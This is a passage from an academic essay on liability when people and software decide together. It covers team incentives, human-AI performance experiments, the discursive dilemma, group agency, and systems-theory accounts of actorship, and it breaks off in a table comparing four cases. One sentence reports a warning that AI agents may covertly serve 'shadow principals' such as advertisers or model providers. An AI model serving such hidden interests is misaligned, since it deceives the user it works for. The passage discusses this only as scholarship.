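The two conditions agree only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, which means each member must receive the full value of any additional output. But if the members divide the whole output, s₁(x) + s₂(x) = x, and differentiating gives s₁′(x) + s₂′(x) = 1. The two slopes cannot both be 1 and sum to 1, so no way of dividing the whole output leads both members to work efficiently.

For example, let output be e₁ + e₂ + 0.5 × e₁ × e₂ and let effort cost each member e²/2. Because of the product term, each member's effort makes the other's more productive, so nobody can split the output into separate contributions. Efficient effort is 2 each, which gives an output of 6, costs of 2 each and a joint gain of 2. If the members share the output equally, each chooses an effort of only 2/3, and the joint gain falls to about 1.11.

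Holmström solves this by bringing in an outsider with a claim on the output. The outsider pays each member 3 if output reaches 6, and otherwise keeps everything. If one member works at 2, the other must do the same to reach the target. Slacking would save at most 2 in effort and lose 3 in pay, so both choose 2, without anyone measuring or dividing their contributions. But both will do nothing if each expects the other to, and the outsider profits when the team fails.

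The same reasoning applies to harm. Suppose each point of false accusations in the original newsroom does $1 million of damage, and the publisher and the supplier could each undo its own change for $5 million. One of them should do so, because that would prevent $8 million of damage. If each has to pay only its Shapley share of $4 million, neither will act, since paying is cheaper. If each has to pay the full $8 million, either has reason to act, and once one has done so, the other need not. Charging both for their but-for contributions, 16 points in total, therefore gives them the right incentives, although it does not divide the harm correctly. The victims have lost only $8 million, so the other $8 million would have to go to an outsider such as the state.

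Beckers and Teubner reject the outlook behind this work. They write that economists are committed to methodological individualism, the view that only individuals act, and so see collective actors as at best an abbreviation for relations between people. They also consider economic analysis relatively indifferent to compensating victims. These objections do not rebut Holmström's result that parties can have the right incentives even when nobody can separate their contributions. Beckers and Teubner's own scheme also ends by dividing the payment among the association's members, according to benefit and control. They add an earlier step, in which the law attributes the wrong to the association, and that step needs a justification other than incentives.

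### When one member is an algorithm

The members of Holmström's team respond to pay, but software does not. When a freelance reporter uses free software that no company maintains, the contributions of the reporter and the software may be as inseparable as those in any newsroom. But the reporter can receive the whole gain and bear the whole harm, so that sᵢ′(x) = 1, and Holmström's problem disappears. For incentives, a team's size is the number of members who respond to rewards and penalties, not the number who contribute.

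With commercial software the team has at least two such members, the publisher and the supplier, so Holmström's problem arises again. An insurer or the state could serve as the outsider. But the supplier does most of its work, such as testing the product, before the reporters use the software. If the software then learns from the reporters' choices, the supplier chooses what it can learn from and how fast, but not how it later behaves in each case. A penalty can still influence the supplier's choices, though less precisely than it influences a person who decides afresh each day.

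Some economists accept mutual adaptation but keep the principal-agent model. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, write that people shape adaptive AI systems, which in turn shape people's goals and values. They also warn of "shadow principals", such as advertisers and model providers, whose interests an agent may serve without the user's knowledge. They conclude that governing such agents requires systems that can measure misalignment. However, if the agent has changed what the principal wants, someone must decide whether to measure misalignment against the earlier goals or the later ones. Stocker and Lehr describe this problem as dynamic and complex but offer no rule for it.

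### Experiments on joint performance

Most experiments on people working with AI compare how well they do together and apart. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

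The AI systems in these experiments are now old, so the averages are mainly of historical interest, but the designs still show what such evidence can establish. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that combined performance is not a simple average of the two partners' performance. This form of non-additivity need not involve dense interaction. In one experiment they describe, people classified 81% of bird images correctly, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%. If the two made their errors independently, both would be wrong on about 5% of images (0.19 × 0.27), and at least one would be right on the other 95%. A person who chose well between the two answers could reach 90% without either partner influencing the other's answer.

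In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which looks more like taking advice than like an association. Vaccaro and colleagues also included only studies that had measured each partner alone, which excluded tasks that people and AI can do only together. The evidence therefore lacks the cases most like Beckers and Teubner's example, since no group of reporters could have read the 11.5 million Panama documents without software.

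Some of the experimental designs record each side's contribution separately. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. According to the article's 2025 preprint, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's in 114 of the 370 results, so the researchers knew what each side had contributed to every decision. In 236 results, participants saw the AI's output while deciding. Researchers cannot tell from a single decision of this kind what the person would have answered alone, although they can estimate the AI's average influence by comparing groups.

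Keeping the answers apart may lead to worse decisions. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which clinicians did better when they worked with the AI's advice from the start than when they gave their own opinion first. Senior clinicians gained almost nothing from advice that came afterwards. Moghaddam and Alipour add that the law favours having clinicians give their opinion first. If this result holds more widely, an organisation may have to choose between better decisions and decisions whose sources it can trace. Contributions would then be inseparable partly because of how the organisation chose to work, rather than because this is an unavoidable property of working with algorithms.

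Riedl and Rosas object that comparing people alone with people using AI cannot show whether the gain is additive. They rely instead on a study by Riedl and Weidmann, which separately estimated the abilities of the AI, of each person alone, and of each person working with the AI. Participants improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone, so they cannot simply have copied its answers. They went from a wrong answer to a right one on 31–38% of the hardest questions, compared with 17–19% of the easiest. Riedl and Rosas take this as evidence of synergy.

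Riedl and Rosas define synergy broadly. If the AI's reply reminds a person of something they already knew, the resulting answer counts as synergistic because it did not appear in the person's solo work. Most people would say that the person knew the answer and the AI prompted it, which separates the two roles clearly. Riedl and Rosas also find that only the human adapted. The gains came from a stable skill in using the AI, including deciding when to rely on it, rather than from back-and-forth adjustment on particular questions. The study therefore supports non-additive effects but not mutual adaptation.

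### Experiments on mutual influence

A simple model shows what researchers would need to know to separate two sides that adapt to each other. Suppose reporters rate the evidence for each accusation from 0 to 100 and publish above 90, while the software recommends publication above 50. After each story, the reporters move their threshold 30% of the way towards the software's, and the software moves 10% of the way towards theirs. Both thresholds settle at 60. In general, if the reporters start at H and move by a fraction p, and the software starts at M and moves by a fraction q, they meet at:

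(q × H + p × M)/(p + q)

Once the reporters and the software have settled, they agree about every story, and a record of the latest one does not show who moved. But someone who knows their starting points and the speeds at which they adapted can work out that the software's starting point had three times the weight of the reporters'. Mutual adaptation makes the contributions impossible to separate only when nobody knows the starting points and speeds, or when the speeds change unpredictably. Like Shapley shares, the weights do not measure fault.

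*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) measured such influence in experiments with 1,401 participants. First, 50 people each looked briefly at 100 arrays of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the arrays were sadder, but participants chose "more sad" for 53% of them. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new arrays as more sad. The program had used the small bias in the noisy data to predict people's answers better.

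A new group of 50 people then judged arrays by themselves, saw the program's answer and could change their own. Before the interaction, they had chosen "more sad" for 49.9% of arrays. During it, the share of "more sad" among their initial answers, given before they saw the program's, averaged 56.3% and reached 61.4% in the last block of trials. When participants saw other people's answers instead of the program's, their own did not change significantly.

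Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but the software learned only once, from the first group, and never from the people it later influenced. In terms of the model above, the software's speed was zero. Because different people took part at each stage, the researchers could measure every step separately. The experiment shows that people adapt to software and that software can amplify what people teach it, but not that the two change each other until their contributions cannot be separated.

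They also separated the influence of the program's answers from that of its reputation, by showing some participants the program's answers labelled "human" and others human answers labelled "AI". Bias rose by 6.4 points when the program's answers were correctly labelled, 3.85 when they were labelled human, 2.49 when human answers were labelled AI, and about 0.85 when human answers were correctly labelled. If the effects of source and label simply added up, the correctly labelled program would have raised bias by about 5.5 points. The actual rise of 6.4 was close to that, and the interaction between source and label was not significant, so these results give no evidence of non-additive effects. With 50 people in each group, however, the study could have missed a modest interaction.

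In a further experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. On each trial they chose how much weight, w, to give their own answer, and the joint decision was:

w × (participant's answer) + (1 − w) × (algorithm's answer)

This formula divides every joint error exactly between the participant and the algorithm. One of the algorithms overestimated by 24.96 points on average, and participants who worked with it overestimated by 2.66. If such a participant chose w = 0.7, the joint error would be 0.7 × 2.66 + 0.3 × 24.96, or about 9.35 points, and the participant's share would be 1.86. But participants had overestimated by only 0.62 points before they worked with any algorithm, so most of that share is a bias that appeared during the interaction.

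Mutual adaptation creates this difficulty for anyone who looks at one decision in isolation. Glickman and Sharot could correct for it because they had measured a baseline, but the correction depends on which baseline one chooses, since the same people overestimated by 1.26 points when they worked with an accurate algorithm.

Participants could not have supplied the missing information themselves. They believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but Glickman and Sharot found that both had influenced them equally. A newsroom without records therefore cannot rely on its reporters to say how much the software affected their judgment.

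Evidence of adaptation in both directions is much scarcer. Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed 50 works on adaptive collaboration and found mutual adaptation in only seven. In eight others the AI adapted to people, in twelve people adapted to the AI, and in 23 neither adapted. Only eleven works followed the partners beyond a single episode. Moghaddam and Alipour aimed to cover the range of mechanisms rather than to sample the literature evenly, so these figures are weak evidence of how common mutual adaptation is in practice. The seven also include a theoretical account of how people and algorithms evolve together, so not all of them are experiments.

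Berger and colleagues found that studies had also neglected human learning. Only 10 of the 74 papers they re-examined had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after their decisions, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed. A typical study had one session of about 30 trials. Human-AI combinations did somewhat better in studies with feedback (g = 0.12) than in those without it (g = −0.17), but the difference could be due to chance or to other features of the studies, as no experiment had varied the feedback itself.

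A few studies let both sides change. *Socioduality* (2026) describes research on reciprocal human-machine learning, in which experts and a machine-learning model classify material over several rounds and each side's feedback informs the next round. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review, lists an experiment on a myoelectric interface, a device that turns electrical signals from the muscles into movement commands. The user learns to produce clearer signals while the decoder learns to interpret them, and the researchers modelled the two as players in a game. The review also lists work from 2009 on automated measures of mutual adaptation between patients and rehabilitation robots. These studies are the closest laboratory counterparts of dense interaction, but researchers who measure how much each side adapts have partly separated the two sides' contributions.

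Beckers and Teubner could reply that a laboratory is unusually orderly. Pedreschi and colleagues (2025) describe the loop between users and algorithms on online platforms as potentially endless. Nobody there has a control group that has never used the system, and a platform may retrain its algorithms before anyone has measured the effect of the current version. A newsroom is easier to study because it can keep old versions of its software, run them on the same documents, and ask some reporters for a judgment before they see the output. It cannot undo any effect the software has had on experienced reporters, but it can compare them with new recruits.

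## Group decisions that no member made

Beckers and Teubner's third premise is that human-algorithm associations make emergent decisions. This can be true even without much interaction among the members, so researchers can study such decisions in a group whose members each answer alone, without first measuring how much they influenced one another.

### Weak and strong emergence

The claim that a group's decision is emergent can be weak or strong. The weak claim is that nobody can work out the group's decision on an issue from its members' decisions on that same issue. The strong claim is that the group's decision does not depend on its members, so the group might decide differently even if they held exactly the same views on everything and the rules stayed the same.

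Beckers and Teubner do not say whether they mean the weak claim or the strong one. They describe collective decisions that "cannot be traced back to individual decisions" of the people or algorithms involved. If "individual decisions" means each member's verdict on the final question, this is the weak claim. If it covers everything the members contributed, it comes close to the strong one. In the abstract of their article on quasi-organisations, they write that there is no longer a "linear connection" between the collectivity and the interactions within it. But the two can still be connected in a nonlinear way, as they are in majority voting. In a committee of 20, the tenth vote in favour changes nothing and the eleventh decides the matter.

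### Two reporters and a classifier

Suppose a newsroom will accuse a man, X, only if an offshore account is his and a payment from it was unlawful. Two reporters, Maria and Tom, and a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) each answer both questions. The last column shows what follows from each set of answers.

| | Is the account X's? | Was the payment unlawful? | Accuse X? |
|---|---|---|---|
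| Maria | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | Yes | No | No |
| Classifier | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every row except the last is consistent. Majorities hold that the account is X's and that the payment was unlawful, but a majority opposes accusing him. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It generalises a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed in courts with several judges.

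If the newsroom votes directly on whether to accuse X, it will not accuse him, although it has found that both conditions hold. If it uses the premise-based procedure, voting on the two questions and letting the answers determine whether to accuse him, it will accuse X, although only Maria would have done so.

The newsroom's decision is weakly emergent. Suppose Tom and the classifier had each answered no to both questions. Maria would still accuse X and the other two still would not, but the premise-based procedure would now clear him. The verdicts on accusing X are the same in both cases but the newsroom's decision differs, so nobody can work out the decision from the verdicts alone. Anyone who has all six answers and knows the rule can calculate it, however, so the decision is not strongly emergent.

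Suppose the newsroom adds a third condition, that X knew about the payment. Maria answers no, while Tom and the classifier answer yes. Each condition now has a two-to-one majority, but each member rejects a different condition, so the newsroom accuses X even though none of the three would.

Such conflicts need not be rare. If three members answered two questions by tossing coins, there would be 64 equally likely combinations of answers. The premise-based procedure would lead to an accusation in 16 of them, but in 6 of those 16 only one member would accuse. Real members agree more often than they would by chance, which makes the conflict less common.

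Christian List and Philip Pettit, two philosophers who have developed the theory of group agency together, proved in 2002 that no cleverer voting rule removes the problem. They showed that no rule can do all of the following:

- accept any consistent combination of answers from the members
- give every member's answers equal weight
- settle each question, including whether to accuse, only from the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for all of them
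- always produce a complete and consistent set of decisions

A newsroom has to give up at least one of these conditions. It can let an editor decide everything, which gives up equal weight. It can leave open any question on which the members are not unanimous, which gives up completeness. Or it can derive the accusation from the other answers, as the premise-based procedure does. Of the three, only the premise-based procedure can produce a decision that no member holds, so a newsroom can avoid such emergent decisions by choosing another rule.

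### Groups that are responsible in their own right

In *Responsibility Incorporated*, Pettit (2007) bases an argument about responsibility on the dilemma. A group that deals with others over time has to keep its positions consistent. If the newsroom reports that the account is X's and that the payment was unlawful, readers can expect it to accept the conclusion or withdraw one of the findings. A group that meets this expectation will sometimes hold views that most of its members reject. Pettit concludes that such a group is an agent distinct from its members.

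In Pettit's account, an agent is responsible only if it faces a choice in which it could do right or wrong, can judge the options with access to the relevant evidence, and has enough control to act on its judgment. A group can meet the judgment condition by asking its members questions of value. The newsroom might ask whether it would be fair to publish before X has had time to reply, and treat the answer like any other finding.

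Control is harder to establish, because a group acts only through its members. Even when Maria presses the button that publishes the story, the newsroom can have control if its rules ensure that somebody, whether Maria or a colleague, publishes it. Pettit compares this to a closed flask that cracks when the water in it boils. A particular molecule breaks the glass, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would.

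Pettit applies the argument to the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. The philosopher Christian List recounts in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, yet the legal proceedings held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. Holding the company itself responsible would make up the shortfall. But the case differs from Beckers and Teubner's newsroom, where every member took due care, because widespread sloppiness suggests that many people were each somewhat at fault.

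In *On the Agency of Certain Collective Entities*, the philosopher David Copp (2006) gives another argument that groups can be responsible. He argues that a collective can do wrong even when none of its members does, because members have reasons and excuses that the group may not share. Suppose Tom learns that X's payment was lawful, but could reveal this only by putting a source in serious danger. He rightly keeps quiet. Maria and the editor, who could not have known, publish the accusation. If the newspaper owed X an accurate account, it has failed him, even though everyone in it acted as they should.

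Whether the example works depends on what "wrong" means. The newspaper has breached a duty to X, but it is less clear that it deserves blame, since nobody who could have stopped the story had reason to. A critic of Copp can accept the breach and say that the newspaper should correct the story and compensate X, as people sometimes must when they cause harm without fault. Copp's thesis has to cover blame as well if it is to show that the newspaper is a wrongdoer and doesn't merely owe X a remedy.

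When Beckers and Teubner claim that people attribute acts in dense interaction to the hybrid, they cite Pettit's article and add that it is relevant to algorithmic as well as human action. They borrow his premise that a group can decide something its members did not decide. The second version of their newsroom example, in which everyone behaved correctly, also depends on Copp's premise that a group can be at fault even when none of its members is.

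Neither premise removes individual responsibility. List agrees that a group agent's action is not automatically its members' action, but holds members responsible in so far as they enacted it, authorised it or designed the organisation that produced it. In the newsroom, these roles might fall to the editor who knowingly publishes, the paper's owner, and whoever introduced the voting rule. List also thinks that these individuals' combined responsibility may be less than the harm seems to warrant. He therefore holds the group responsible as well, whereas Beckers and Teubner hold the group responsible because they think nobody else can be.

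List warns against inferring a group's responsibility from such a shortfall. A hurricane may cause enormous damage for which people bear little responsibility, but this does not make the hurricane responsible. To be responsible, an entity must first have the right capacities. Beckers and Teubner's case for attributing the wrong to the association rests on the inference that List rejects.

### Does the classifier judge?

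The dilemma disappears without the classifier. Maria and Tom agree that the account is X's but disagree about the payment, so neither procedure produces a majority for accusing him. Two people who decide by majority can never face the dilemma, because a majority of two requires both of them. The newsroom's emergent decision therefore depends on giving the program a vote.

The program can have a vote without believing anything. Maria and Tom could get the same pattern of answers by tossing a coin for each question instead of using the classifier, and the newsroom could make the same accusation. Weak emergence is therefore easy to produce, but Pettit's conclusion is harder to reach because his argument concerns groups that hold judgments and can defend them.

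List compares groups with AI systems. In his account, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. Brains, computers and organisations can all meet these conditions, and he suggests that a group agent is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. But he adds that some weaker AI systems may be better seen as "advanced tools". By his conditions, a program that only matches names to accounts looks more like a tool than an agent, because it represents something about the accounts but has no evident goal to act on.

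Another approach is to ask whether it helps to interpret a system as if it had beliefs and goals, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. *Artificial agents among us* (Laukyte, 2017) considers a thermostat set to 25°C in a room at 15°C. We can interpret its behaviour as an attempt to warm the room without supposing that it wants anything. Laukyte argues that artificial agents can qualify for rights and responsibilities on the same terms as groups, but only if they can also interact sensibly with others and meet further conditions, so passing a test of rationality would not be enough to hold the thermostat responsible. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) argues that even a robot has beliefs and desires only in a metaphorical sense, because how it functions explains its movements without making it an agent in the full sense.

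Two details of how classifiers work strengthen the case for treating their output as evidence. First, many produce a score, and a person chooses the cut-off that turns it into a yes or no. Suppose the program puts the probability that the account is X's at 45%. With a cut-off of 50%, its answer is no. If the editor had set the cut-off at 40%, its answer would be yes, two of the three members would support accusing X, and there would be no dilemma, although the program's information about X would be the same. Second, the classifier produces no output about whether to accuse anyone. A reader of the table infers its "no" in the last column from its other two answers.

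These details matter less for a language model that reviews the whole file and returns a verdict with reasons. But List also requires a responsible agent to be able to make judgments about right and wrong and respond to them, so that others can challenge it with reasons. Pettit calls this ability being "conversable". In 2021, List saw no obstacle in principle to an AI system having this ability, but he did not claim that any had it. Philosophers have not settled how this requirement applies to groups of humans and AI systems. David Storrs-Fox opened a 2025 University of Oxford workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, with a talk titled "Can a Mixed Human-AI Group Agent be Blameworthy?"

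Beckers and Teubner could avoid the question by requiring judgment only of the group. List accepts that an organisation may be able to respond to reasons only because its human members can, but thinks this does not matter as long as the organisation responds. When X's lawyer writes to the newsroom, its editors can consider the letter and withdraw the story, even if the classifier understands none of it. But then the newsroom responds to reasons through its staff, as any company does, and the classifier could be part of its equipment.

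The program still differs from equipment such as a printing press, because its answers can settle the decision. List observes that a group agent consists of its members, while people only cause an AI system to be as it is. He does not discuss what this implies for mixed groups. If all three members were people, their views and the rule would fix the decision. In the mixed newsroom, the views of the human members, Maria and Tom, are not enough to fix it, because the newsroom accuses X if the classifier's answer on the payment is yes and clears him if it is no.

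### The members and the procedure

The most direct objection to group agency is that nothing in the example goes beyond the members' answers and the rule for combining them. List and Pettit accept this. List says that a group's attitudes supervene on its members' attitudes, so if the procedure stays the same, the group's attitudes cannot change unless some member's do. The dependence is holistic, because the newsroom's position on accusing X may depend on what its members think about the account and the payment. List considers this enough to make the group a distinct agent, but it falls short of what Beckers and Teubner claim if they mean that nobody can trace the decision back to the members' contributions, because readers can trace it in the table.

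If the members and the procedure together determine the decision, whoever chose the procedure may be held responsible for the decision, because the procedure's effects are often foreseeable. Suppose each of three members has an 80% chance of answering a given question correctly, and their errors are independent. The probability that at least two of them answer it correctly is then 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%.

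Now consider people who own the accounts in question but made lawful payments. The premise-based procedure falsely accuses them when a majority is right about the account and wrong about the payment:

0.896 × 0.104 ≈ 9.32%

If the members voted directly on the accusation, each would support it with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and at least two would do so with probability:

3 × 0.16² × 0.84 + 0.16³ ≈ 6.86%

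The difference of about 2.5 points consists entirely of false accusations that only one member would have made. The premise-based procedure also leads to accusations against 80.3% of those who did make unlawful payments from their own accounts, compared with 70.5% under a direct vote. An editor who chooses the premise-based procedure accepts more false accusations in exchange for more true ones, and can be asked to justify that choice.

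A defender of group responsibility can reply that the editor's choice may have been justified. An editor who weighed the error rates carefully and chose a reasonable rule has done nothing wrong, but X was still falsely accused. But if the choice was reasonable for the editor, it is hard to see why the same choice, made on the same information, was unreasonable for the newsroom.

The defender might answer that the newsroom had more information than the editor did. Tom had grounds for thinking the payment lawful, and the classifier's data suggested that the account belonged to someone else. So the newsroom as a whole had reasons to doubt both parts of the accusation, though no one person had them all. Failing to bring those reasons together is a more promising basis for a fault of the group. But news organisations usually make somebody responsible for doing that. The fault belongs to the group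 alone only if nobody had this task or whoever had it did it carefully, and only if nobody was careless in setting up the newsroom that way.

Some procedures grow out of habit. Over years, reporters in a newsroom may come to follow the software on certain questions without anyone having decided that they should. Nobody designed that rule, but the owner still has List's authorising role. An owner who lets the newsroom publish accusations can reasonably be expected to find out how it reaches them. Individual responsibility is hardest to assign when a careful owner would have had no reason to examine the habit.

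### The firm as a nexus of contracts

Methodological individualism, which Beckers and Teubner object to in economists, gives a more general reason to reject group agency. It holds that facts about individuals can, at least in principle, explain every social phenomenon, including what groups do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* traces much of the dispute over group responsibility to this view. Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) applies the view to companies, describing the firm as a legal fiction that serves as a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts among individuals. They argue that a firm's behaviour, like a market's, results from many people's choices, and that it is a mistake to attribute intentions to either.

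Individualists can explain a market price that no trader would have chosen by citing the traders' choices and the rules of exchange. They can explain the newsroom's accusation in the same way, by citing the members' six answers and the rule that combined them. The discursive dilemma therefore does not refute individualists. Jensen and Meckling can accept weak emergence and still deny that there is any agent besides the members.

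List answers individualists by arguing that if the best theories of a subject require some property, people have a provisional reason to believe the property is real. Economists model firms as agents that maximise profit, and scholars of international relations model states as agents with strategies. Since these theories depend on treating firms and states as agents, List concludes that people have reason to regard them as agents.

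Jensen and Meckling would dispute the first step, because they wrote their article partly to replace the profit-maximising firm with an account of the individuals inside it. Such an account works better for some groups than for others. It may be impossible to give for a large company whose staff and shareholders keep changing, even though the company's strategy remains easy to describe. For two reporters and a classifier, it fits in a small table. List's argument gives little reason to treat such a small group as an agent, and he excludes much ordinary cooperation. When workers strike or villagers provide a public good together, he writes, the agents are still the individuals, even if they share intentions and produce a joint effect. To count as an agent, a newsroom would have to behave in such a stable, organised way that explaining what "the newsroom" wants is simpler than explaining what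 each person in it wants.

Beckers and Teubner contrast the economists' work with sociological studies of the relations between people and algorithms. Individualists and List both accept that relations and rules affect the result. They disagree about whether treating the group as an agent explains anything that its members and their relations don't, and Beckers and Teubner's contrast does not address that question.

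### From the example to the newsroom

The dilemma proves that a newsroom can accuse someone even though every member answered consistently and most or even all of them would have rejected the accusation. If they also answered carefully, the false accusation need not involve any carelessness in the work on X's case. The weak form of Beckers and Teubner's premise 3 is therefore possible.

Dense interaction may make such decisions less likely. In the earlier model, where reporters and software move their thresholds towards each other, they end up agreeing about every story, so the joint decision matches each individual decision. Something similar would happen if Tom and Maria discussed the payment until they agreed. The dilemma arises only if members still disagree when the newsroom combines their answers, and mutual adjustment often reduces disagreement. Beckers and Teubner would have to describe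 a process in which people and software influence each other heavily but still disagree enough to produce a decision that no member made.

In most newsrooms, an editor reads and approves the finished story rather than putting it to a vote. If the editor has considered the whole case, the accusation is one member's decision after all. A person also made the final decision in nearly all the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied.

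More realistically, a newsroom might make an accusation that nobody has fully considered because it divided the work. Software might match thousands of names to accounts while reporters examine only whether the payments were lawful. If the editor sees a summary that presents both findings as settled, no one has weighed the doubts about the account together with the doubts about the payment. The accusation then follows from two findings, as in the premise-based procedure, but there is no vote and no table to show the conflict. Whether the editor should have asked for more than a summary depends on how reliable the matches had been and what the editor knew about them.

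The arithmetic also doesn't settle who accused X. Readers might name the reporters, the newspaper or the consortium, and a court would normally look for a legal person such as the publisher. The association of reporters and software would count as the accuser only if people treated it as a unit that makes its own decisions. Whether they do depends on social conditions that a voting rule can't create.

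## When an association counts as an actor

A voting rule can produce a decision that no member made, but the decision belongs to the group only if people treat it as the group's. Luhmann's two conditions for a collective actor are that it describes itself as a unit and that acts are attributed to that unit. A newspaper meets both. Its editorial writers state what "this newspaper" believes, and readers say that the paper accused X, whichever reporter wrote the story. Because the accusation is attributed to the paper, its staff have to defend or withdraw it the next day, even if they had no part in it.

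Whether a group counts as an actor depends on the society around it, and the criteria vary from one part of society to another. Teubner argues that international politics turns territories into actors called states, because a territory can take part only if it can communicate as one body, and that markets do the same for firms. A social movement can be a powerful political actor without having legal rights or duties, as trade unions were at the start of the twentieth century. Readers, customers and courts may therefore disagree about whether an association of people and software is an actor without any of them being wrong.

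### Double contingency

To extend this account to software, Teubner uses double contingency, a concept from the sociologists Talcott Parsons and Edward Shils that Luhmann developed further. Two people are in a relation of double contingency when each chooses according to what they expect the other to do, and each assumes that the other is choosing in the same way. For example, when two people meet in a narrow corridor, each steps left or right depending on where they think the other expects them to go, and they may block each other twice before one gets past. Someone dodging a falling rock is not in this relation, because the rock has no expectations about what they will do.

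Software can put a reporter in a similar position. Suppose the newsroom's software ranks documents by how likely Maria is to open them. Maria knows this, so she no longer opens a file just because she is curious about it, since the software would then show her more like it. She chooses what to open based on how it will affect the software's predictions, which are themselves based on what she opens.

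Teubner sees this as a way of coping with uncertainty. People who cannot tell what goes on inside an object first treat it as a black box and test how it reacts. They then act as if it chose its reactions in response to their own choices. Usually they also assume that it is addressable, meaning it can understand them and answer. They still do not know how the object works, but instead of asking what causes its behavior, they ask how it will respond as a partner, which they can explore by acting and watching. For example, someone playing chess against the computer Deep Blue can ask what it is threatening without knowing how it calculates.

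For software, Teubner drops most of the third assumption. An output counts as communication if people can take it as an utterance that tells them something, and can respond to it. He compares this to prayer, in which the exchange continues whatever the status of the other party. He thinks such interaction succeeds only with adaptable software and domesticated animals. Baecker, in *Who Qualifies for Communication?*, also questions whether only humans can communicate, and points out that earlier societies included spirits, gods and animals.

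Other systems theorists doubt that people relate to machines as they do to each other. The sociologist Elena Esposito speaks of "virtual double contingency". *Die technische Kontingenz der Kommunikation* explains that, in her view, users of opaque data processing encounter more than a reflection of their own choices, because something foreign to them also enters the result. The article uses her concept to correct the sociologist Armin Nassehi, who wrote that drivers enter into double contingency with a navigation device, a claim it calls imprecise at best. In Esposito's terms, Maria's software would be a quasi-person, whose output can surprise her even if the software has no view of what she expects.

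Even if Teubner is right, double contingency cannot distinguish an association from digital assistance. The publisher's description of *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence* presents double contingency as the risk of hybrids. But in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, Beckers and Teubner use it to explain how an algorithm acquires a social identity as somebody's agent. A user who tells an assistant to book a cheap flight also has to guess how it will interpret "cheap". Double contingency may explain why people treat software as a partner, but it is no reason to treat the two partners as one actor.

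### A person and a tool

For that step, Teubner turns to Latour, who holds that a person and a thing can together form a third thing that acts. For example, a man with a rifle can rob a bank, which neither could do alone, and he might never have considered the robbery if he were unarmed. In Latour's view, the robber is the man and the rifle in combination.

In Teubner's account of Latour's theory, a thing qualifies as an actant if it resists explanation by existing scientific knowledge, so that people have to experiment with it. In a hybrid, people speak and sign on behalf of the combination.

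Teubner himself raises the objection that if the people in the hybrid do all the talking and signing, it may simply be a group of people with equipment. He answers that the software's strong influence on the people gives the hybrid preferences of its own. However, strong influence is not enough to make something part of an actor. The weather influences nearly everything a farmer does, but nobody treats the farmer and the weather as a joint decision-maker.

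Teubner's example is complex electronic contracting in which no human takes part, an odd choice because it leaves out the human half of the hybrid. Lawmakers had also found a simpler solution in Section 14 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which he quotes. That section allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what they did. Courts attribute the contract to the parties who used the software, so they do not need a hybrid to explain who is bound.

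According to Teubner, only some hybrids count as actors. People and software may affect each other without communicating. If people treat the software's outputs as communication, a social system emerges, but others will treat that system as an actor in its own right only "under certain limited conditions." Teubner compares hybrids to corporations but does not list those conditions in the lecture.

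### The four marks

*Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* comes closer to a list. Beckers and Teubner describe a range of relations between people and algorithms, from short individual interactions through loose networks to collective associations. They give the associations four marks:

- attributed actorship, meaning that others treat the association's acts as its own
- an internal division of labour
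- pooled resources
- distributed competences, where a competence, as lawyers use the word, is the authority to decide a certain kind of question

They do not define the marks or say whether an association needs all four. The first mark is also the status that the list is supposed to explain, while the other three describe how a group works and might give people a reason to grant that status.

The last three marks are familiar features of organisations, which explains the term "quasi-organisation" in the titles of the two articles on hybrids. Both titles pose the comparison as a question. The term suggests a group that works like an organisation although nobody founded it as one, so it may have no charter, name or list of members. Beckers and Teubner look for the "organizational qualities" of human-algorithm associations in the English article, and in the German one they ask whether the association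 itself can be the unit of action.

Ochs (2025), a sociologist at the University of Kassel, describes how their book compares associations to organisations in his review of its German edition. In their view, an association resembles an organisation because it can be responsible for an act even if its members are not, and treating it as an actor avoids a gap in liability. This gives courts a motive for recognising associations as actors, but it is not evidence that anyone already does. Ochs also reports that the book models digital assistants on organisations, so the comparison does not distinguish associations from assistants.

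### Four cases

The table applies the marks to four cases. The last is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), in which holders of digital tokens vote on proposals, and programs on a blockchain carry out many of the decisions.

| Mark | User and chatbot | Surgeon and robot | Newsroom and software | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed actorship | Rarely | No, people credit or blame the surgeon or hospital | Yes, but to the newspaper | Yes |
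| Division of labour | Slight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pooled resources | Little beyond the conversation | The hospital supplies them | Yes | Usually a common treasury |
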